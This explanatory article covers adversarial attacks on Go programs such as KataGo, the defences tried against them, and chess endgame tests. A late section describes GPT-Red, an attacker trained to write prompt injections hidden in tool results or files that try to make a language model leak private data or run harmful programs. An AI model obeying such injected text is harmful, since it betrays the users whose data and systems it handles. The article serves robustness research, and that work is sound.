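This model of KataGo is exact only when KataGo plays without search. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search every time the adversary's search needs a reply from KataGo, which multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. For an adversary with 600 visits facing KataGo with 4,096, that could take about 2.5 million network evaluations per move. Wang and colleagues therefore used the simpler version for most of their work, even against opponents that did search.

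The last part of the training method was a curriculum of gradually stronger opponents. KataGo's developers publish old versions of its network, and the adversary that learned the cyclic attack began with a very early one. Each time it won more than half its games, it moved on to a later version. Once it reached the strongest network, KataGo began to use search, and the number of visits roughly doubled at each step up to 131,072. During this stage, the adversary had to win 75% of its games before advancing.

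### The pass attack

The first adversary wins by getting KataGo to end the game too early. In a typical game, the adversary secures one corner and lets KataGo take the rest of the board. It then places a few stones inside KataGo's area and passes. KataGo could easily capture those stones, but it passes too, and the game ends with them still on the board. Under the computer rules, the empty points around them touch both colours and count for neither player, so the adversary's corner is enough to win.

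This adversary won 99.9% of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network playing without search. Training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. In 250 games examined more closely, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After KataGo's last move, its network estimated a better than 99.5% chance of winning and predicted a victory by about 135 points on average, when KataGo was one move away from losing by about 86.

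Some Go players objected that this was not a real exploit, because it works only under computer scoring rules. Some suspected that KataGo had passed because it was set up to be polite to human opponents, who find it tedious to play on in a decided game. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off all such options, and that KataGo's training had used these computer rules more often than any other set. Gleave and colleagues add that KataGo has no built-in information about how humans score a game, so it is largely luck that the attack fails under human rules. They also suggest that the weakness may have lasted for years because no human could use it to win.

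These were real losses under the rules KataGo was set to use, but the attack was fragile. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, the first version of the study (2022), reported that the attack won more than half its games against KataGo when KataGo used enough search to be near-superhuman. When the team repeated the tests with settings closer to those of real matches, the attack stopped working once KataGo had 32 visits. Without search, KataGo was also vulnerable to much cruder attacks. A version from about a quarter of the way through its training lost every game to a program that played random legal moves.

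Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when every remaining legal move was inside territory that was certainly its own. The patched version was about as strong as the original, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against it. In response, they trained a new adversary from scratch against the patched version.

### The cyclic attack

The new adversary found the cyclic attack. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, the adversary plays White and KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits. The adversary opens poorly, and before move 10 KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances is above 90%.

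At move 20, the adversary starts to build a small group, which most players would call dead, in one quarter of the board. Elsewhere it plays close to the edges and leaves the centre to KataGo. KataGo's stones surround the small group and join up behind it, forming a ring. From move 74, the adversary takes more than 100 moves to surround the ring from the outside. KataGo often plays elsewhere during this time because its network rates the ring as safe.

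At move 189, KataGo could still save the ring and win by a huge margin. Wang and colleagues think even someone who had played for only a few months might find a saving move. KataGo plays a different move and can no longer save the ring. It does not recover in the remaining 109 moves.

In most of the games that the adversary wins, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. The adversary gives up most of the board to set the trap, so it loses badly when the trap fails. *Cyclic attack*, a page by FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the team worked, lists games against KataGo with 10 million visits. The adversary won six of these by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost two by 127.5 and 282.5.

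The adversary had 600 visits in all of these tests:

| KataGo's visits | KataGo version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

The tests against the original version matter because they show that the cyclic attack does not depend on the patch, which had a weakness of its own. In some positions the best move is to pass, since whoever plays first loses stones, but the patched KataGo had to play. Another adversary the team trained learned to set up those positions, and it lost to the original KataGo.

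Training the cyclic adversary took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, but fewer than 2% as many games. Most of the adversary's training computation went to KataGo's searches in the later stages of the curriculum. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits.

### What more search does

More search helps KataGo but doesn't remove the weakness. A Go expert on the team picked ten positions from lost games where KataGo had one last chance to win. With the original 1,600 visits, it chose a losing move in all ten, but with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight.

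The adversary partly made up for this by setting deeper traps. KataGo's last chance came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture of the ring in 25 games it lost with relatively little search, and 8.4 moves before the capture in 25 games it lost with 10 million visits. The team also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and gave it a billion visits to find the right move, but it chose a losing move in all five.

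The adversary also lost some games because of its own search. In a sample of ten losses, it had always set up a ring or something very close to one, and in four it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn. In some of these games, the adversary's model of KataGo, which left out KataGo's search, predicted that KataGo would not defend, so the adversary did not treat the capture as urgent. The real KataGo was searching and saved the ring.

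### Humans, KataGo and the adversary

These results form the loop Wang and colleagues were looking for, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. The novice on the team beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. One flaw in this test, according to FAR AI's *Human games*, is that the adversary predicted the human's replies as if it were playing KataGo. Better predictions might have helped it a little, but the team doubts that it would have won many more games against humans, because it also did poorly against some older KataGo networks.

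An attack can be fitted so closely to its target that it works less well against weaker networks from earlier in training. By the end of its training, the pass adversary beat the strongest network almost every time but won only about 22% of its games against a network from a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. Partway through its training, the cyclic adversary used a cruder trap that worked well against strong networks without search but less well against a very early one. The early network played many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save its stones.

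### Transfer to other programs and to human players

The cyclic adversary also won some games against two other strong Go programs without training against either. FAR AI's *Transfer* reports that the adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, which could use up to 40,000 visits, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, which could use up to 80,000. In all these games, the adversary predicted its opponent's moves as if it were playing KataGo.

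In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a member of the team notes that a human who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked player would have a rating of about 3,245, which is within the world's top 250. David Wu reports in the same discussion that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo all badly misjudged test positions with rings. The adversary's win rates against the other programs are probably low more because it was trained to beat KataGo than because those programs can resist the attack.

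Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert and a strong amateur roughly comparable to an international master in chess, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. The attacker builds a small group inside the program's area, lets the program surround it, and then surrounds the program's ring. The attacker must also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

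Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a public Go server, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. Pelrine also won games in which that program started with three, five and nine extra stones. With nine extra stones, a professional would beat practically any opponent, human or machine. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each program used 100,000 visits. In the KataGo game, the inner group was in place by move 36, the ring was surrounded by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

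In PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board game ever*, Pelrine says the method was not "super-difficult" to learn and that a human opponent would have found it "easy to spot". Other players have since used it against the programs Sai and FineArt. Pelrine had learned a general plan that worked from different positions and against different programs, so these human wins rule out the explanation that the adversary had merely memorised exact sequences of moves that happened to confuse one network.

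### The attack on a copy of AlphaZero

At about the same time, Timbers and colleagues attacked a copy of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose training method KataGo largely follows. They used a method called approximate best response. Because the opponent's strategy is fixed, its replies can be treated as part of the environment, which turns the two-player game into a one-player problem. The best solution to that problem is the best response to the opponent, and a learning program that solves it imperfectly finds an approximation.

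In Go, the procedure is close to Wang and colleagues'. The attacker uses a tree search that takes the victim's moves from the victim's policy output, and a curriculum gradually increases how much the victim searches. In poker, the opponent's cards are hidden, so the attacker also calculates how likely each hand is given how the opponent has played.

Wang and colleagues report that this attacker won 90% of its games against the AlphaZero copy without search and 65% against it with 800 visits. They compared the copy with two older Go programs and with Lee Sedol, and estimated that with 800 visits it would rank somewhere between the world's top 300 players and slightly above the best human. KataGo with 10 million visits is unquestionably superhuman, so the win rates in the two studies aren't directly comparable.

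Gleave and colleagues consider two teams finding different exploits in different programs strong evidence that AlphaZero's way of training leaves weaknesses. But the exploits may not differ in kind. In the discussion of their article, a team member said that a final position in an early version of the DeepMind paper looks quite different from the team's own games, although there are no full game records to check. A reader then pointed out that the early version describes a glitch in how AlphaZero evaluated passing near the end of the game. That sounds much like the pass attack, and patching it and attacking again might have uncovered the ring problem in AlphaZero too.

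### Why self-play left the weakness in place

Fictitious play is an idealised form of self-play that converges to unexploitable strategies. Each player repeatedly computes the best response to the average of the opponent's past play. The cyclic attack could not keep working under this process, because while it did, a best response would use it or something at least as damaging, and later strategies would have to cope with it.

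KataGo never calculates a best response. In its self-play, both copies use the same network to judge positions. If that network rates a doomed ring of stones as safe, the defending copy does not save it and the attacking copy does not try to capture it. To find the attack, one copy would have to play dozens of moves that its own network rates as poor. The adversary had a separate network, which learned from the results of games against KataGo.

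Wu has a theory about why the network misjudges rings. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer a point on the board mostly receives information from adjacent points. A simple way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone. This works if the group is a line or a branching shape. In a ring, the total can go round more than once and include the same liberties again, so a group with three liberties might look as if it had six or nine.

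When Wu edited positions to break the ring, the misjudgement disappeared, even if the inner group was still surrounded. Wu was more than 70% confident in the general explanation. Gleave and colleagues trained networks whose layers cover larger areas of the board, and these had the same problem, which is weak evidence against the explanation. But the networks learned from KataGo's old games, which contained very few such rings, so the lack of examples could also have caused the problem.

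Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. KataGo's network had trained on about 57 million games, so its training data could have included tens of thousands of examples. But a counting rule that works in more than 99.9% of games leaves very little average error for training to reduce, and a rule that also handled rings would be harder to learn. After Wu set a small share of the self-play games to start from ring positions, KataGo's judgement of many of them changed greatly within two months.

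The pass attack also suggests that the training data is at fault. Just before the pass that lost KataGo the game, the adversary's much smaller network predicted the final score with a mean squared error of about 3, compared with almost 50,000 for KataGo's. A small network could judge these positions very accurately after training on enough of them.

### What a successful attack proves

A successful attack proves that a winning strategy exists, however rarely ordinary opponents would play that way, and anyone can check it by replaying the games. The win rate also gives a lower bound on exploitability. The adversary won 36 of 50 games against KataGo with 10 million visits, which puts the bound at about 0.22 out of a possible 0.5. Allowing for the small number of games, the adversary's true win rate is probably at least 58%, which would mean an exploitability of at least 0.08.

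A stronger adversary would probably have won more games. The adversary lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, and the Go expert found that in five of them it had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. The team tried those five positions again with a search that modelled KataGo's own, and this search found the right move in each, although one position required 100,000 simulated KataGo visits. Winning those five games would have raised the win rate from 82% to 92%.

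A weakness found by training against a copy of a program matters in practice, because people use programs that don't change between games and an attacker can often get a copy. It is less clear that the attacker deserves credit for winning, since arguably any fixed player would lose to an opponent who had practised against an exact copy a million times. A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* makes a similar point about Magnus Carlsen. If someone used a perfect simulation of Carlsen to train a program that found a winning trick, it would be debatable whether that person had really beaten him. Every practical Go program must have some weakness, but the one these attackers found was surprisingly simple. Pelrine learned the trick from the adversary's games alone, and a human opponent would probably have seen it coming.

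### Why a failed attack proves much less

Gleave and colleagues recall that they considered cancelling the training run that found the cyclic attack, because the new adversary was making so little progress against their patched KataGo. They let it continue because they had some idle processors, and a few days later it began to win. Had they stopped, the patched KataGo would have beaten its first attacker in all 1,000 games and held out against a second, while remaining just as vulnerable to the cyclic attack.

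KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts had played against it and used it to analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before.

A weak attacker can make a player look less exploitable than it is. Timbers and colleagues tested two attackers against a player that acts at random in a two-player form of Texas hold'em poker. Their own attacker won about 90% of what a best response could win, while an older method that relies on poker-specific rules of thumb won about 65%.

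Bayes' rule shows how much a failed attack should change someone's mind. Suppose a system has a serious weakness with probability *w*, and that the attack would find it with probability *q* if it exists. After a failed attack, the probability of a weakness is

$$\frac{w(1-q)}{w(1-q)+(1-w)}$$

Before the KataGo project, about half of the people who gave Gleave an opinion thought such a weakness was very unlikely to turn up, and the other half thought it obviously existed. At *w* = 50%, a failed attack lowers the probability that a weakness exists to 17% if the attack had an 80% chance of finding an existing weakness, but only to 44% if it had a 20% chance. A successful attack raises the probability to 100% in both cases.

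For a new system, *q* is hard to know. Testers can hide known weaknesses in a program and count how many the attacker finds, but weaknesses that nobody has thought of may be harder to find than the planted ones. Reporting how the attacker's success changed with more computation also helps. But in the KataGo study, the win rate stayed near zero for a long time before it rose, so a flat curve would have been a poor reason to stop searching.

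## Attempts to make Go programs resistant to attack

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three natural defences: training on ring positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network. They then trained new attackers against each defended program, and every program lost most of its games to at least one attacker at some superhuman or near-superhuman setting, usually through another version of the cyclic attack. This happened even though Go seems like a good place to fix such a weakness, since the program is far stronger than any human, an attacker can only make legal moves, and a novice can quickly learn how to stop a cyclic attack.

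### Three definitions of robustness

Any practical Go program will lose to a perfect player, so Tseng and colleagues proposed three standards that a good program could meet.

A program is human-robust if it makes no losing blunders that a person would avoid. The definition uses a hypothetical observer who knows how the game will go and can hand control to a human of ordinary skill at any moment. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a much better result. The observer chooses the moment because nobody could expect a human to foresee when a much stronger program is about to go wrong. The word "intentionally" excludes luck, since beginners often waste moves capturing stones that are already dead, and this sometimes spoils a cyclic attack by accident.

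The second standard is the cost of training an attacker. If *C*(*a*) is the computation needed to train attacker *a*, the training-compute robustness of program π at level *p* is

$$R_p(\pi)=\min\{\,C(a): a\text{ wins at least a fraction }1-p\text{ of its games against }\pi\,\}$$

where the attacker may use no more computation per move than π does. Any successful attacker gives only an upper bound, since a cheaper one may exist. There is also a trivial bound at *p* = 50%. Anyone who repeats the program's own training gets an equal opponent, which wins half the games, so an attack is informative on this measure only if it costs much less than that.

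The third standard, inference-compute robustness, is how quickly the program's results against an attacker improve as it searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly its results improve against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If the program needs to add much more search to beat the attacker than to beat the copy, it is bad at correcting its own mistakes.

### KataGo's training on ring positions

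In December 2022, KataGo's main training run began using hand-written ring positions as the starting point for 0.08% of its self-play games. Go players online found further examples, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks defended well against the original cyclic adversary. But when Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further, it won 47% of its games against the May 2023 network playing with 4,096 visits.

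Tseng and colleagues attacked the December 2023 network, which had received over three times as much of this training. One of their adversaries found a weakness that involves the superko rule rather than rings. This rule forbids any move that would recreate an earlier whole-board position. KataGo adds a stone next to one of its own, and the adversary captures the pair with a single stone. KataGo would normally capture that stone in return, but this would restore the position from before KataGo added its stone, so the rule forbids it. The adversary's next move gives a dead group a second eye, which brings the group back to life.

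FAR AI's *Positional adversarial training* describes one of these games. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It first offered two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless. A gift at move 344 revived one of the adversary's groups, another at move 366 decided the game, and KataGo lost by 10.5 points. The mistake is strange because the network has an input that marks moves forbidden by superko, and the gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule.

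The gift attack won 91% of games against KataGo with 512 visits, eight times as many as this network needs for superhuman play. The attack's win rate falls sharply above about 1,000 visits. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had learned the original attack, could reproduce the gift attack only when KataGo was limited to a single visit, and failed several times at 256 and 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the attack requires KataGo to search enough to rate taking the gift highly but not enough to calculate the consequences, a balance that is hard for a human to control.

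The same attacker won no games against the older network that Wang and colleagues had studied, even when that network had only four visits. But Wu found that older networks also misjudged positions from the gift games, so the weakness had probably existed for some time, and this attacker was probably too specialised to steer an older network into it.

The December 2023 network also remained vulnerable to attacks on its rings. Tseng and colleagues took the attacker that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it against a series of newer ones. It won 65% of games against the December network with 4,096 visits. The group inside the ring almost always had the same shape, perhaps because KataGo's extra training had ruled out other shapes. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy this attack at 512 visits. In the winning game, a threat to capture other stones seems to have diverted KataGo's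 search from the danger to its ring.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all 200 test games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which builds a larger, more oblong ring. It won 56% of games against the May 2024 network when that network used 65,536 visits, about a thousand times what it needs for superhuman play.

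This attack took only 293 GPU-days of new training (one GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day), or 0.7% of the estimated compute used to train the May 2024 network. The figure rises to 9% if it includes the training that the attacker inherited from its predecessors. The attack's win rate was still climbing when the team stopped the run to save money on expensive high-visit games. Pelrine found this version much easier to imitate, and beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

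### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's main run might have failed only because so few of its games contained rings, so Tseng and colleagues tried training with many more. They started with the original cyclic adversary and the older KataGo network, which had had no ring training. In each round, they trained KataGo further, with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and repeated the process until they had nine defenders and nine new attackers.

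Playing with 256 visits, each defender soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it trained on. It could also still beat the earlier attackers, because games against them stayed in its training data. But its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though the attackers play Go very badly apart from their one trick.

The ninth defender had not been trained against the ninth attacker, which beat it in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. This attacker makes a small diamond-shaped group inside KataGo's ring. Attackers from other rounds had used larger inner groups or placed them elsewhere on the board. A person who knew how to beat one of these attacks could almost certainly beat them all, usually by capturing the inner group in time, but KataGo's networks seem to have learned to treat them more as separate cases.

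The ninth attacker had an unrealistic advantage, since it inherited training against all the earlier defenders. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two attackers without access to those defenders. One started from a very early stage of the original attacker's training, before rings appeared in its play, and learned its own version of the cyclic attack. It leaves many of its stones in atari, where KataGo could capture them on the next move. KataGo instead connects two parts of its ring by filling the ring's last safe liberty, and loses the whole group. This attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits. The other, which opens by passing for several moves, won 91% at the same setting.

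Both attackers used 600 visits per move, more than KataGo's 512. To test whether the extra search explained their wins, the team reduced the attackers' search and left KataGo at 512 visits. These two attackers and the gift attacker still won 55% to 91% of games with 64 visits, and 13% to 29% with no search.

Both kinds of adversarial training also seem to leave some of the same weaknesses, even though the nine-round defence used a different starting network and a very different mixture of games from KataGo's official version. The ninth attacker won 36% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, without having trained against it.

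The defence also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the original KataGo network won 66% of its games against the ninth defender. Both were still clearly superhuman, so a user worried about attacks might accept weaker play in exchange for reliable protection, but this defence didn't provide it.

### A transformer in place of a convolutional network

Wu's explanation of the cyclic attack is that KataGo's convolutional network judges groups by a local rule that miscounts liberties around a ring.

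Tseng and colleagues tested whether convolutions were responsible by training a Go program with a vision transformer. This network divides the board into patches of two points by two, and each layer can pass information directly between any two patches. They trained the program by self-play, much as KataGo was trained. They used only games generated by the transformer programs, so it could not have copied misjudgements from KataGo's games.

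The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer program at 512 visits without further training. After more training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the program with a cyclic attack and found this attack the easiest of these human replications.

The transformer made the same kind of error on a small board. The team built a ring position that Black should win on an 11-by-11 board. With 512 visits, the program gave White an average winning chance of 79.9%. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. With more search, the program evaluated the unbroken ring correctly by 2,048 visits. Because the error occurred on a small board, it is less likely that the network had too few layers to connect distant parts of a ring.

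These results show that the weakness does not require convolutions. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a commenter who had suspected that convolutions were inherently vulnerable conceded that this seemed to be wrong. The local-rule explanation could still be right. A transformer can pass information over long distances, but training may never require it to. If a rule based on neighbouring stones works in almost every self-play game, a transformer could learn it too.

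Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause, but say deep learning in general might be responsible. The experiment can't show which, because the transformer program also learned by self-play and probably saw few rings. It also wasn't trained on KataGo's hand-made positions for a notoriously difficult opening, and a professional beat it by playing that opening.

Architecture may still make some difference. At the same playing strength, the transformer seemed slightly less vulnerable to the original attack than a small convolutional network the team trained for comparison. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) describes ResTNet, which alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. According to Tseng and colleagues, in an early version of this work the hybrid network handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network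 of similar size, but was still vulnerable.

Sources differ on whether the team's own transformer program was superhuman. *Beyond the Board*, FAR AI's summary of the study, says it was, but FAR AI's *Vision transformer* calls it "just shy of superhuman" with 32,768 visits. The paper estimates its Elo rating at 3,863 with that many visits and 3,974 with 65,536, compared with a human record of 3,877. The higher rating would imply a win rate of about 64% against a player with the record rating. That lead is modest, given that the estimate is based mainly on games against other programs.

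The program's results against people are consistent with top professional strength but don't prove it. It reached ninth place on a public Go server, where the leading players are mostly other programs. It also won two of three games against professionals, but one win came after the professional agreed to avoid the difficult opening. For these games the program searched on 64 threads, which makes play faster but slightly weaker, and its estimated rating at that setting was 3,848. The 78% attack result came from the slower, stronger single-threaded version.

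### What the defences achieved

The cost column below gives the total computation used to train each attacker, including computation inherited from earlier attackers, as a share of the computation used to train the defended program.

| Defended program | New attack | Attacker's cost | Win rate with less search | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% at 512 visits | Falls sharply above 1,024 |
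| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring with a fixed inner shape | 13% | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large ring | 9% | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine-round defender | Ninth attacker | 26% | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
| Nine-round defender | Ring with stones in atari | 5% | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |
| Nine-round defender | Ring after opening passes | 9% | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 |
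| Transformer program | Dense ring | 467% | Not listed | 78% at 65,536 |

The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. The original cyclic adversary, which still won 72% of games at ten million visits, took 2,223 GPU-days to train. Tseng and colleagues estimate that this is 10% of the compute used to train KataGo, while Wang and colleagues had estimated 14%. The three ring attackers that still worked against the defended versions of KataGo at 65,536 visits took between 3,671 and 7,337 GPU-days in total each, and all of them won less often.

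Some of the defended programs also satisfied the third definition of robustness against particular attackers. With more search, they overcame the gift attack and the atari version of the ring attack about as readily as they improved against copies of themselves. None satisfied this definition against the strongest attackers. All the programs failed the first definition, because an amateur could easily have avoided the losing moves.

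The transformer result provides little evidence about the second definition. Training the attacker took 467% as much compute as training the transformer, mostly because the attacker had inherited a long training run against the much more compute-intensive KataGo. Repeating the transformer's training would have taken less compute and produced an opponent that won half the games. Even the attacker's additional training alone took 73% as much compute as training the transformer. The attack matters mainly because it shows that the transformer still makes blunders a human would avoid.

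Training a program to stop a known attack takes much less compute than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, training the defenders took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues see this as a reason for some optimism. If researchers could generate a large and varied collection of attacks with little compute, training on all of them might eventually protect programs against the whole class.

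However, that ratio makes the defender's position look better than it is. A developer has to deal with every version of an attack, because an attacker needs only one that works. Attackers can also build on each other's progress, as the 293 GPU-days for the large-ring attack show. Once the attack exists, using it may take almost no resources, since Pelrine learned it from the game records alone.

The two attackers that Tseng and colleagues trained independently against the nine-round program stopped improving and won at most 5% of games at 4,096 visits. The ninth attacker beat the program most of the time at the same setting, despite never having trained against a defender with more than 512 visits. Someone who had seen only the first two attackers' results might reasonably have concluded that the program was safe with that much search.

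Tseng and colleagues suggest other approaches that they did not test. One is to train the program against a growing population of different opponents instead of a single copy of itself, which might discover attacks such as rings automatically. Another is to let the program keep learning while an attacker practises against it. This would help against an attacker who needs thousands of games against a fixed target, but it changes the threat model. Neither method alone would prove that no attack remains.

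### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has changed considerably since the May 2024 network. Version 1.16.0, released in April 2025, began recording a new kind of training data for experiments with estimating the value of individual moves. According to the release notes for version 1.16.5, from May 2026, developers could by then train transformers experimentally, but the playing engine could not yet run them.

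KataGo later switched to transformers, according to its training site. Version 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026, was the first official release to support transformers, which the developers described as stronger and more efficient than all their earlier models. On 25 August they uploaded the first transformers to the main training run and prepared to use them for self-play. In September they reported that training was going well but that technical problems were probably still holding the transformers back. The strongest confidently rated network on the site is now a transformer.

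That ranking comes from games between KataGo networks, so it measures ordinary strength within one family of programs. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have trained a new attacker against these transformers and published the results. So there is no good evidence about how well the transformers resist the newest forms of the cyclic attack, or any attack designed specifically for them.

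The earlier transformer experiment suggests that rings could still be a problem, but it is not a close substitute for testing the new networks. Tseng and colleagues trained their program for only 563 GPU-days, without hand-made ring positions. KataGo's official run has far more data and had used such positions for about 17 months by May 2024. The new networks may handle known rings much better but still have trouble with unfamiliar ones, as the May 2024 network did.

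### Self-play between attackers and language models

OpenAI has used a larger version of this arms race to protect language models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained mainly to produce prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads during a task, such as a web page or an email. A successful injection might make the model send private data to the attacker or run a harmful program.

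In each training exercise, GPT-Red can usually alter either one tool response, such as a search result, or a small set of unprotected files. It can test drafts on the target model and revise them before submitting a final attack. It earns a reward if the attack follows the restrictions and succeeds. The target earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing its original task, and both sides learn from the results.

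In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of tricks, a problem that resembles the Go results. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained GPT-Red against many different defenders, which encouraged it to look for each one's weaknesses. In a smaller controlled experiment, defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust than those trained against a fixed one. This is better evidence for the method than a comparison between successive OpenAI models, which differ in many other ways.

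OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time. The team held back some complete sets of tasks, the whole area of agentic coding, and the stronger half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks for testing. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. Errors in some of the tests made a perfect score impossible. On attacks that imitate the model's own private reasoning, resistance rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

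As a more independent check, Wallace and colleagues replayed a set of human-written attacks from a 2025 public competition against GPT-5.6. After they corrected one grading error, none had succeeded. They also had GPT-Red write new attacks for the competition's scenarios and let it test drafts on GPT-5.6. Its average success rate was below 4%, much lower than against OpenAI's earlier models.

An average success rate of 4% could still matter to someone facing a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeded. This is only an illustration, because real attempts at the same task are probably not independent. The tests also left out protections that surround the model in OpenAI's products. Wallace and colleagues write that "robustness remains far from solved".

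Prompt injection is also a much less well-defined problem than Go. A Go attacker has at most a few hundred legal moves each turn, and the rules determine who won. An injection can be almost any text or image, and judging whether it succeeded sometimes requires another language model. OpenAI's tests therefore cover a much wider variety of situations but can examine only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

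For judging worst-case reliability, the most important difference is how the researchers tested the finished system. Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers against each defended Go program. GPT-Red could adapt its drafts to GPT-5.6, but it had learned its general strategy against other models, and Wallace and colleagues do not describe training a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6. The nine-round Go program also did well against the attackers from its own training, but it then lost to the next attacker.

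## Game programs checked against perfect play and against themselves

A failed attack is weak evidence that a program is safe, and each new attacker can take thousands of GPU-days to train. Two other tests work without an attacker. One compares a program's moves with perfect play in positions where someone has computed the exact answer. The other works even when the exact answer is unknown. The tester gives the program two inputs whose correct answers must match, such as a chess position and its mirror image, and looks for pairs where its answers differ.

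### Chess endgames with known answers

An endgame tablebase lists the result of perfect play by both sides from every position with few pieces left. Complete chess tablebases exist for up to seven pieces, counting the kings. In the studies below, a chess program makes a mistake if its move turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. A move that only delays a win still counts as correct.

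Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's design. In nine endgames with three or four pieces, they tested every position where a mistake was possible, about 20.7 million in all. In a master's thesis on the same project, Haque (2021) added a random 1% of the positions in a harder endgame, king, queen and rook against king and queen, including 830,716 where a mistake was possible.

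| Leela's visits per move | Mistakes, three pieces | Mistakes, four pieces | Mistakes, five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.009% | 0.23% | 1.86% |
| 400 | 0 | 0.0035% | 0.086% |
| 800 | 0 | 0.0012% | 0.052% |
| 1,600 | 0 | 0.0004% | 0.028% |

Training and search both greatly reduce errors. A network from very early in training chose a wrong move in 10% of the four-piece positions without search, and in 0.8% with a 400-visit search. The strong network, with 1,600 visits, made 89 mistakes in 20.6 million four-piece positions. Its error rate in the five-piece endgame was about 65 times higher. Haque chose that endgame partly because it contains difficult positions, so the extra piece may not account for the whole difference.

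For the smaller endgames, these results don't depend on an input distribution, because the test covered every relevant position. With 400 visits, Leela made no mistake in any of the 2,429,734 rook-against-rook positions. But a program that never makes a mistake in this sense could still fail to win a won game. It could stay in winning positions without making progress until the opponent claimed a draw, which the rules allow after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. Haque and colleagues left for future work the question of how often Leela would do this.

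### Where the chess mistakes gather

Haque and colleagues grouped positions by how many moves away checkmate was. Without search, Leela's network made mistakes most often at distances that few positions share, even when mate was close. A likely reason is that such positions were also rare in Leela's training games, although nobody counted them. A 400-visit search corrected most of the mistakes where mate was close.

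A long win can be easier for Leela to find than a short one. The longest win in the five-piece endgame takes 131 moves, counting both sides, and Leela's network picks a winning first move without any search. In a much shorter problem, White has a pawn one step from promotion, and a rook is checking the white king. Two king moves win, but Leela chose a third that only draws. On a scale where 1 is a certain win and 0 is a draw, its network rated the position after the drawing move at 0.91 and the position after one of the winning moves at 0.85. The search took about 12,000 visits to overcome this error.

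More search can also make a program's choice of move worse for a while. In one five-piece position that Haque examined, Leela selected a winning move for the first 36 visits. It then switched to moves that only draw, and did not return to a winning move until about 80,000 visits.

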